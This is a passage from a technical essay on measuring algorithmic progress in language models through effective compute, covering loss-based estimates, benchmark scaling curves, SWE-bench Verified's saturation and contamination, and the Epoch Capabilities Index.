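Another option is to measure loss on text written specifically for evaluation. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract concepts from the questions in 16 benchmarks, find related web text, discard irrelevant passages and rewrite the rest as new questions with analyses and solutions. This produced 86,102 samples in six domains, such as knowledge, basic mathematics and code generation. Loss on the new text predicted average benchmark scores in each domain with a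 typical error of about four percentage points, across open models from several companies. The result is impressive, but the curves seem to have been fitted to the same models used to measure the error, which makes the error look smaller than it would be for new models. The test text also reflects the benchmark designers' choices about what matters. Because a Qwen model wrote the text, models trained on similar machine-written text may predict it unusually well.

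### The main loss-based estimate of progress

Ho and colleagues used loss to measure algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023. They collected perplexities for over 400 language models, from around 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own, on two WikiText datasets and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They chose these old test sets because researchers had reported results on them for many years. About 231 of the models also had the publication date, parameter count and amount of training data they needed.

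Their model starts from the Chinchilla formula, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. The formula replaces N and D with N × e^(at) and D × e^(bt), where t is the time in years since a reference date. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

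The fitted values in the first version, from March 2024, imply that a is about 0.06 and b is 0.9, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. The reported median, from repeated resampling of the data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Only the sum of the two rates is reasonably firm. In the resampling, a higher value of one went with a lower value of the other, so the fitted split, which taken literally means that nearly all progress came from needing less data, is unreliable. The model also can't separate the effect of better data from that of better ways to learn from the same data.

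The estimate was robust to several changes to the method. Ho and colleagues normally left out the loss floor E, which they couldn't estimate well, and including it gave a halving time of 8.8 months. Adjusting for the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary gave 8.0 months, and counting repeated data in different ways gave 3.5 to 9.2 months. They also tried a simpler approach, which tracked the least compute needed to match one model. The halving time was 5.9 months for the loss of GPT-2 and 14.9 months for that of Megatron-LM, another early model, so it depends on the level of performance, as it did for image classification.

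Ho and colleagues gave a less certain estimate in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. Their preferred model gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling all the statistical models they tried gives 7.5 months, with a range of 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract rounds these to "approximately every 8 months" and 2 to 22 months, and calls the range a 90% interval, although the body of the paper calls it 95%. A halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain each year, and the rounded range corresponds to yearly gains of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

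Later work has found problems that the interval doesn't cover. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the data don't record how good each developer's methods were. If, in any given year, the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the statistical model will attribute their low losses to compute, and so overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. If the best developers use less compute than others, the error is reversed. In a simulation, the bias reached a factor of four in either direction. *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill's summary of the note, finds only "weak evidence" for the ninefold overstatement that Ho concedes is possible.

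Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues challenge the assumption that a method gives the same gain at every scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to the transformer increased effective compute by a factor of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about 77 at the compute scales used in 2017, and more at larger scales. The historical data could hardly have shown whether the gain depends on scale, because when Ho and colleagues let the steepness of the curves vary, the models fitted about as well as their preferred one.

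Other approaches give a wide range of rates. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach and colleagues, finds 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5-fold from METR's time horizons, close to the loss-based figure, but their estimate of how much compute improves performance is based on only two model families. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* replaces loss with a capability index and gets 16-fold to 60-fold. It tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least training compute, so it includes gains from copying stronger models, which would help explain the high figure. The original loss-based rate of 2.8-fold a year is still plausible as a rough estimate for pretraining, but it shouldn't be treated as a measured constant.

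### Does equal loss mean equal capability?

Effective compute based on loss treats two models with the same loss as equally good. Researchers have tested this assumption by looking for models that have the same loss but perform differently on tasks.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with nearly the same loss can perform differently on later tasks. They generated simple artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in missing words until they nearly reached it. Among these models, larger ones did better on later tasks than smaller ones. Continued training improved task scores after the loss had stopped falling, and adding a training objective designed to worsen performance on later tasks did so without raising the loss.

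Models with the same loss can perform differently after further training because loss depends only on output probabilities, and different internal workings can produce the same probabilities. Those internal workings mattered in Liu and colleagues' experiment because they trained their models further on each task or trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states. If people only prompted the models, two with identical probabilities would give identical answers. Real models also have not reached the lowest possible loss, so the experiment shows what can go wrong more than how often it does.

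#### Training data

Differences in training data are the best-documented problem with using loss as the metric. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared over 6,000 checkpoints (saved versions of models), plotting each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For models trained on the same data, the points fell along one curve. When the researchers changed one factor at a time, switching the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it a little, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect.

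Two of their models show how large the data effect can be. A Llama model trained on C4 and another trained on FineWeb-Edu both had an average loss of 3.58 across the five general test texts, but their average losses on benchmark answers were 4.78 and 4.04. Nearly all of this gap comes from MMLU, where the losses were 5.33 and 2.24. The model trained on C4 was slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense. So the educational text seems to have improved exam-like knowledge but little else, and the average loss on general text didn't reflect the improvement.

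The effect of data on loss is at least regular. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found simple curves linking the losses of models trained on very different datasets, including one made up entirely of code and others containing no code. An analyst could use such curves to translate losses between datasets, but would need several models trained on each, so the method doesn't work when only one model from a competitor is available.

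Changing the data partway through a run causes the same problem within a single model. When Sun and colleagues switched training data between two stages, the same ordinary validation loss corresponded to a different level of task performance after the switch. Loss on their purpose-built test text kept a consistent relationship with task performance. Developers now commonly train in stages, so ordinary validation loss is less useful even for tracking their own models.

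#### Architecture

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that architecture has limited influence, but their results include an exception. When trained on FineWeb-Edu, the larger Llama model had a lower average loss on general text than the matching Mamba model (3.58 against 3.63) but a higher loss on the benchmark answers (4.04 against 3.88). The smaller pair showed the same pattern.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports a clearer case with looped transformers, which pass their input through the same layers more than once. A 12-layer model looped twice scored 34.3 on mathematics problems, compared with 29.3 for an ordinary 24-layer model, despite having half the parameters and worse perplexity. A likely explanation is that looping gives a model more computation steps but no more room to store facts, and predicting ordinary text depends heavily on stored facts. Loss on ordinary text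 will therefore tend to understate the value of designs that mainly improve reasoning.

#### Overtraining and fine-tuning

Training a small model on a lot of data keeps lowering the loss, and it is popular because the resulting model is cheap to run. But it may also make the model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and trained each to follow instructions. Before this step, each checkpoint was better than the ones before it. Afterwards, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed at the level of the checkpoint that had seen 1.5 trillion tokens, which had taken half the compute to train.

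Springer and colleagues trace the decline to growing fragility. They added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models at different stages of training, and it did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. They didn't see the decline in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. That isn't very reassuring, because it is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model at the same token count and about 1,900 for Llama-3-8B, a popular open model.

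Changing an ordinary training setting can also raise a model's loss while improving its later performance. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss. A setting of 0.3 raised the loss but gave better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In four of the five groups of models, the best setting after fine-tuning was higher than the best setting for loss. The two were the same in the fifth group, which had the largest models, at 4 billion parameters. The effect may fade as models get larger, although one group is weak evidence for that.

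These results concern how well a base model responds to further training. Loss also does not measure the gains from post-training itself, which can be much larger.

### Where loss works well

Within one model family, loss predicts task scores very well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores against loss for checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Models of different sizes fall on the same curve, whereas on most tasks they fall on different curves when scores are plotted against training compute. The paper finds that models of different sizes also share a curve against loss in Pythia, an open model family with many released checkpoints.

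Loss can predict capability even across some differences in training. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. When average accuracy on five benchmarks is plotted against validation loss in bits per byte, the results for all the methods and model sizes fall on one curve. The same is true for harder tests in mathematics, programming and trivia, but the models were too small to score much above chance on these, so the comparison used loss on the correct answers, which is easier to predict from validation loss than accuracy is.

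*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested eight training recipes on models with 150 million parameters, and loss tracked accuracy less closely there. All seven altered recipes produced lower loss and higher average accuracy than the standard one, but the recipe with the lowest loss didn't produce the highest accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, which is within the noise for models that small.

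Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined published data and found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, followed a linear trend only 39% of the time. This makes it hard to forecast scores from loss, but it matters less for effective compute, which only requires that models with equal loss have equal scores. That can be true even when the relationship between loss and scores is too irregular to extrapolate. The 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues rely on this distinction, and assume that equal loss implies equal scores only while the pretraining data stays fixed.

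Loss is well suited to comparing two optimizers or two attention mechanisms on the same data. It is much less suitable for comparing models from different companies or years, because their training data differ. If better data accounts for most recent progress, as Anson Ho suspects in Epoch AI's newsletter, then loss on general text is weakest at measuring the main source of that progress.

### Checks before relying on loss

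Most of these checks are cheap compared with training a model, and several can be run on checkpoints that already exist.

1. Plot task scores against bits per byte for the baseline's checkpoints, then add the new model. If it sits clearly above or below the baseline's curve on most tasks, equal loss no longer means equal capability. For small models, use the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy.
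2. Calculate effective compute separately for web text, code and scientific papers. If the figures differ several-fold, the result depends mainly on the choice of text, and a single average will mislead.
3. Score both models on text of the same kind written after they finished training. If the new model's lead on the standard test text shrinks sharply on the fresh text, suspect leakage.
4. Check whether the developer changed the training data partway through. If so, draw separate curves of score against loss for each stage. If the curves don't meet at the switch, don't compare losses across it.
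5. Fine-tune both models on the same few tasks, tuning the learning rate for each. If the one with the lower loss comes out behind, use scores after fine-tuning for any decision about models that people will adapt.
6. Repeat some baseline runs with different random starting points and a wider search over settings. If the baseline's loss improves by a large part of the gap to the new model, the comparison is mostly measuring how well somebody tuned the baseline.

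If a model fails the first check, it needs a second effective-compute figure, based on the tasks where its results departed from the curve. If it fails only the third check, a cleaner test set may be enough.

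## Using a single benchmark as the metric

An analyst who distrusts loss can instead match the new model and the baseline on their benchmark scores. The calculation is the same, but the reference curve is harder to use. Small models all score at chance. Scores then climb over a few tenfold increases in compute and flatten just short of 100%. The benchmark is of little use for measuring effective compute outside the range where scores climb.

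### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive the shape from loss. Suppose a question has one right answer, T tokens long. The model's reducible loss on each token falls as a power of training compute:

L = A × C^(−α)

The loss floor drops out because a definite answer, unlike ordinary text, leaves almost nothing to chance. By the definition of loss, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−L). To get the question right, the model must get all T tokens right. If each token is an independent draw, the probabilities multiply:

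accuracy ≈ (e^(−L))^T = exp(−T × A × C^(−α))

With little compute, accuracy is close to zero. As compute grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute follows an S-shaped Gompertz curve. It rises from zero quite sharply, is steepest at 37% accuracy and approaches 100% slowly.

If every token must be right, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time will complete a 20-token answer only 12% of the time, while one at 99% per token will succeed 82% of the time. When scores are near 100%, the error rate is roughly the number of tokens in the answer times the reducible loss per token, so halving the errors means halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute with the Chinchilla exponent. By the same formula, doubling the length of the answer moves the whole curve of score against compute to the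 right by a factor of 90 without changing its shape. This is one reason why benchmarks with long answers stay near zero for so long.

The independence assumption comes from an earlier version of the argument, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They concede in a footnote that the assumption "is not true". It does little harm for a single question, because a language model's probability for a whole answer is always the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before. The formula is therefore exact if L is the average loss on that particular answer and the model samples from its probabilities.

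The derivation becomes less accurate when one value of L represents a whole benchmark. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a total loss of 0.1 over the answer, and half are hard, with a total loss of 4. The average loss of 2.05 predicts a score of 13%, but the real score would be 46%, with nearly all the correct answers coming from the easy half. The curve therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, which benchmark designers seldom choose deliberately. The derivation also leaves out that many questions accept more than one wording, and that a model that reasons at length can correct a wrong step. It is a good reason to expect an S-shape, but the analyst has to fit the curve's position and steepness to data.

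### What a percentage point is worth

A logistic curve, which is a simple S-curve, shows the effect on effective compute. On this curve, the logarithm of the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. In the table below, it rises by 2 for every tenfold increase in compute, an illustrative figure. The last column gives the ratio of the top to the bottom of the 95% range in effective compute, counting only the uncertainty from having just 500 questions.

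| Change in score | Extra compute it represents | 95% range at the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 1.05× | 1.5× |
| 80% to 81% | 1.08× | 1.7× |
| 90% to 91% | 1.14× | 2.0× |
| 95% to 96% | 1.31× | 2.6× |
| 98% to 99% | 2.2× | 5.3× |

A one-point gain in benchmark score corresponds to 5% more compute in the middle of the curve and more than twice the compute near the top. A one-point scoring error, from a wrong answer key or a badly parsed reply, therefore barely changes the estimate of effective compute at a score of 50% but makes it badly wrong at 98%.

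Assumptions about the top of the curve matter just as much. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, the real ceiling is about 98%, and a model that scores 97% has about 3.5 times the effective compute that an analyst would calculate with a ceiling of 100%. The type of curve matters too. A logistic and a Gompertz curve with the same slope at 50% are hard to tell apart in the middle, but reaching 99% takes 200 times the compute needed for 50% on the logistic curve and 860 times on the Gompertz curve.

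On the logistic curve in the table, the score rises from 10% to 90% as compute grows by a factor of about 160, which is roughly the largest gain that one such benchmark can measure with any precision. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year and that better methods contribute another factor of ten. Together, these would raise effective compute by a factor of 160 in about 15 months.

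Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, show that the estimated rate of progress can depend heavily on the score chosen. They estimated how long it took for the compute needed to reach each of five accuracy levels on ImageNet to halve. (They counted only a model's best guess, a stricter rule than the top-5 accuracy that Hernandez and Brown used.) The halving time was 7.7 months at 60%, 7.5 at 70%, 6.7 at 80%, 5.4 at 84% and 0.67 at 88%. The last figure would mean a gain of about 250,000-fold a year, which is not credible. The best models trained without extra data scored around 87%, so probably very few models had reached 88%, and those few had appeared within a short time.

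Nearly all the instability comes from the last four percentage points of accuracy. The halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4 between 60% and 84%, but by a factor of eight above 84%. At the lowest of the five levels, which is close to AlexNet's accuracy, the estimated halving time is about half the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining models themselves. So in the middle of the range, the choice of models and the method of estimating their compute can matter more than the choice of threshold.

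### The dispute over sudden jumps

A reference curve is of little use if the score jumps from zero to a high value between two neighbouring baseline models. Wei and colleagues reported many such jumps in 2022 and called them emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack, and which therefore couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

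Their main experiment tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When a reply counted only if every digit was right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. Performance improved steadily with size when the researchers scored the same replies by how many changes each would need to become correct.

Small test sets had exaggerated the effect. A model that gets one question in a thousand right will score zero on a 200-question test about four times out of five. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

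They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires the reply to match the target text exactly, and the other gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. The 92% figure proves little alone, because these are very common ways to score a test. Better evidence comes from rescoring the tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, seemed to improve suddenly. The sudden improvements disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

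The argument explained many of the leaps, but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the BIG-Bench analysis for counting a leap only if the total improvement was at least 100 times the typical step between models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count, since the total improvement is only 8.5 times the typical step. The survey also finds that discontinuities remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

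Experiments with finer scores support the same conclusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* measures checkpoints' accuracy, probability of the correct option, and Brier score on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. All three start to improve only once pretraining loss has fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models learned addition from different random starting points, their scores on sums longer than those in training fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. However, that measure was the loss on the worst token in the answer, which is nearly as strict as requiring every digit to be right.

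*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but that others show up in continuous measures and in models' internal workings. That seems right, and an analyst can check a particular jump by rescoring the same replies more finely to see whether it goes away. If it does, the finer score gives a usable curve. If it doesn't, the analyst needs more baseline models around the jump, each trained from several random starting points. Without them, the effective compute assigned to a new model that lands in the gap could be off by the whole distance between two baseline models.

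Finer scoring is harder than it sounds for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that whether a model picks the right option also depends on the probability it gives to the wrong ones. A model that puts 40% on the right option answers correctly if it puts 20% on each of three others, but fails if it puts 45% on a tempting wrong one. Its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

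### How well compute predicts benchmark scores

Since a new model at the frontier usually beats every baseline model, the reference curve must also hold beyond the data.

Early evidence was fairly encouraging for broad tests. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, covered 36 models from 11 families, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Owen converted each model's size and data into the compute that an optimally balanced model would need to reach the same loss, and fitted S-curves to the scores. When he left out the larger models and predicted their scores one order of magnitude ahead, the average error on the combined score was six percentage points. The predictions required some models whose scores had already begun to rise, because it is hard to tell from the low, flat part of the curve when the climb will start.

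Scores on individual BIG-Bench tasks were much harder to predict, with an average error of 18 points over the same distance (Owen, 2024). On the logistic curve used above, a six-point error around a score of 50% changes estimated effective compute by a factor of 1.3, and an 18-point error changes it by a factor of 2.4. The models tested are now several generations old, and none had the long reasoning and heavy post-training of current ones, so these figures are best treated as describing older models only.

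In the 2025 re-analysis by Lourie and colleagues, only 39% of the 46 tasks followed a linear trend. On some of the other 28, scores fell as models improved, or rose and then fell. On others, scores were too noisy to show a trend, had no trend, or jumped suddenly. Small differences in set-up also changed the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The two groups differed in model design, the wording of the task and the number of answer options.

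The 39% figure overstates the problem for effective compute, because the re-analysis counted an S-curve as a failure unless a simple transformation made it straight. A breakthrough makes the analysis harder, but with enough baseline models an analyst can still match each score to one amount of compute. That isn't possible when scores fall or fluctuate as compute increases. For example, if the baseline scores 60% at both 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, a new model that scores 60% has no single effective compute.

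Results from Apple are much more favourable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on 12 benchmarks. They kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 20 for the main fit, which skips loss and goes directly from compute to the score Q:

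−log(Q) = A / C^α

Fogelson and colleagues derive this same curve, with the answer length T absorbed into A, but the Apple team chose it because it fitted the data. For multiple-choice tests, the Apple team first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. For example, a score of 40% on a test with four equally likely options becomes 20%. They measured the guessing level with ten tiny models instead of assuming it. This was sensible, because the level on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 29%.

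Krajewski and colleagues used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to predict benchmark scores directly from compute for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was two percentage points, ranging from half a point on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They also tried the usual two-step method, which predicts loss from compute and then the score from loss. In that comparison, the two-step predictions missed by 6% to 7% of the score on average, compared with 2% for the direct predictions, because errors in the predicted loss carry over into the score.

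The fitted exponents for GSM8K, 0.82 for model size and 0.65 for data, are a useful check on the earlier derivation. At a fixed ratio of data to model size, model size and data each grow as the square root of compute, so the exponent for compute is between about 0.33 and 0.41, compared with 0.154 for loss on ordinary text. Close to the ceiling, halving the errors would therefore take five to nine times the compute, far less than the 90 times implied by the loss exponent. For ARC-Easy, the compute exponent is about 0.19, and halving the errors would take about 40 times the compute. The benchmark curves are still S-shaped, but their steepness varies by benchmark and can't be inferred from a loss curve. With the GSM8K exponents, the 5.6-point error corresponds to a factor of roughly 1.5 to 1.7 in effective compute.

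Good predictions under these conditions are compatible with the re-analysis by Lourie and colleagues. The Apple team used one training recipe and well-known benchmarks, and dropped any run that scored less than five points above chance. When they retrained models on C4, which contains only web text, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance, and only eight of the 12 benchmarks stayed clearly above it. A baseline trained on C4 would therefore have no usable reference curve for programming. The experiments also stopped before post-training, and their 6.7-fold extrapolation is small compared with the gains analysts usually want to measure.

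Krajewski and colleagues also tried to estimate each benchmark's ceiling from the scores. This gave believable figures of 90% to 95% for three benchmarks, but 51% for WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, which they think is unlikely to be correct. When the best models are still far from the ceiling, their scores hardly constrain where it is, so someone has to read the questions to find it.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

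OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it soon became the standard test of programming by AI agents. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. It is called "Verified" because people checked the tasks to remove unfair ones. In each task, the model is given a reported problem with the software, and automated tests check whether its change to the code fixed the problem.

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models' training data had included its problems or solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the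 total, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject working solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

Multiplying the two percentages shows that at least 16% of all the tasks were faulty, so a model that solved every task properly might score only about 84%. The exact ceiling is uncertain, because a model can pass a faulty test by luck or by remembering the expected fix. On the logistic curve used above, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over those six months is worth a factor of 1.5 in effective compute if the ceiling is 100%, and a factor of 4.2 if it is 84%. Progress may therefore have been quite fast even though it looked like stagnation, because scores were already close to the ceiling.

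Contamination, by contrast, inflates the estimate. Suppose a model can really solve 70% of the tasks and has memorized solutions to a third of the rest. Its score is 80%, and its estimated effective compute on the same curve nearly doubles. Comparing it with a baseline model doesn't cancel the error if the baseline was trained before the benchmark came out, because that model can't have trained on it. Older benchmarks therefore tend to overstate newer models' abilities. Faulty tests and leaked solutions distort the same score in opposite directions, so nobody can tell whether an effective-compute figure from late SWE-bench Verified results is too high or too low.

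OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks from both public and private code, but it was also useful only briefly. In a later post, OpenAI reports that the best models' score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that it has since examined this benchmark in a similar way.

### Picking a benchmark and retiring it

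The most important requirement is that the baseline models and the new model all score on the steep part of the curve. Many benchmarks fail this immediately. The hard ones that separate today's best models are beyond any baseline from 2020, which would score zero at every size anyone trained. A suitable benchmark should also meet these conditions:

- At least three or four baseline models score five points or more above measured chance, and their scores keep rising with compute.
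- The new model scores below about 90% of the ceiling, after someone has checked by hand the questions that the best models get wrong.
- There are enough questions for the precision needed. With 2,000 questions, the 95% range at a score of 50% shrinks to a factor of about 1.2, from 1.5 with 500.
- The tasks are private, or newer than the training data of every model in the comparison.
- The score allows partial credit, or the analyst can get the model's probabilities and calculate a finer score alongside the official one.
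- The wording, the number of answer options and the scoring code stay the same for every model.

It also helps to know how much of the new model's training data its developer targeted at this kind of task. A gain from such data is real, but it may be weak evidence of how well the model performs on other tasks.

Analysts should set the conditions for retiring a benchmark before they see the results, because people who like the current ranking will tend to find reasons to keep the benchmark. A reasonable rule is to stop using it for new models once the best score comes within five points of the checked ceiling. SWE-bench Verified would have reached that point at about 79%, some time in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it. Analysts should also retire a benchmark at lower scores if faulty questions make up half of the best models' remaining failures, or if models do clearly worse on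 newly written tasks of the same kind.

Before dropping the old benchmark, the analyst should run several models on both it and its replacement, including the strongest baseline models that score above chance on the new one. If no baseline model does, the new benchmark has no reference curve for that baseline. The analyst can then adopt a more recent baseline and say so, combine results from many benchmarks, or report only that the new model's effective compute exceeds that of the largest baseline model.

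## Using an index of many benchmarks as the metric

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single one can cover a decade of models, and each tests only a few skills. Heim and Koessler's "nominal basket of benchmarks" would cover more. They compare it with GDP per capita, but the comparison is weakest on weighting, because statisticians can weight goods by price and benchmarks have no prices. A plain average treats ten points on an easy test as equal to ten on a hard one, and it only works if every model has taken every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids both problems by estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the scores.

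### How the index works

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve links them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The equation predicts these scores for two models:

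| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model with an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model with an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |

The models are ten ECI points apart, which corresponds to a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty level better, but its scores rise from 20% to 80% over only about 13 ECI points, compared with 35 for WeirdML.

Most models have taken only a few of the tests. The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Models that have taken several tests make it possible to compare the others. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, a new model scores 50% on the hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. These two scores alone can't show how far apart the models are. But if a third model scores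 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, the equation puts it 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 20 points below the hard test's. The new model is therefore 40 points ahead of the old one, which would score about 2% on the hard test.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The equation depends only on differences in capability, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

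The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so any relationship between the index and training compute has to come from the data. In earlier work from 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced models' benchmark results to a handful of components, which rose in line with the logarithm of training compute within certain model families. The ECI reduces each model's results further, to a single number.

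### From index points to compute

To turn the index back into compute, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes a straight line:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If two models are ΔC apart on the index, the weaker model's method would need e^(ΔC/k) times as much compute to match the stronger model. That factor is the ratio of their effective compute.

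Estimating k requires models that share a recipe and differ only in scale. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, on an older version of the scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With that value, GPT-5 has about 520 times the effective compute of GPT-4. The same benchmark scores give a ratio of 190 with the k from Llama 2 alone (0.20) and 6,300 with the k from Llama 3.1 alone (0.12).

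To estimate the pace of progress, the researchers calculated b for each model and measured how fast it rose. Among the most capable models at each date, it rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. So the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. They repeated the calculation for the models with the highest b at each date, which were the most efficient but not always the most capable, and got about ninefold. The results depend heavily on which family supplies k:

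| Source of k | k | Yearly gain, most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly gain, most efficient models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

A low k means extra compute raises capability only a little, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

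When they estimated k from every model with a known amount of training compute, k rose to 0.22 and the yearly gain fell to 2.7-fold, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. But newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from methods. A regression on both compute and release date gave a yearly gain of 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40, but the same two causes are difficult to separate there too. Using families with a single recipe is the soundest of these approaches, but 12 models are too few to give a reliable estimate of a number that goes into an exponent.

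Conversions on the current scale have the same problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes k to be about 6.5, so a ten-point lead equals 4.7 times the compute. Rescaling the Llama average instead gives a k of roughly 4 to 5, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set to 130, so the same lead equals 8 to 12 times the compute. Anyone who converts an ECI score into effective compute should state the k they used.

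### Why catch-up estimates are so much higher

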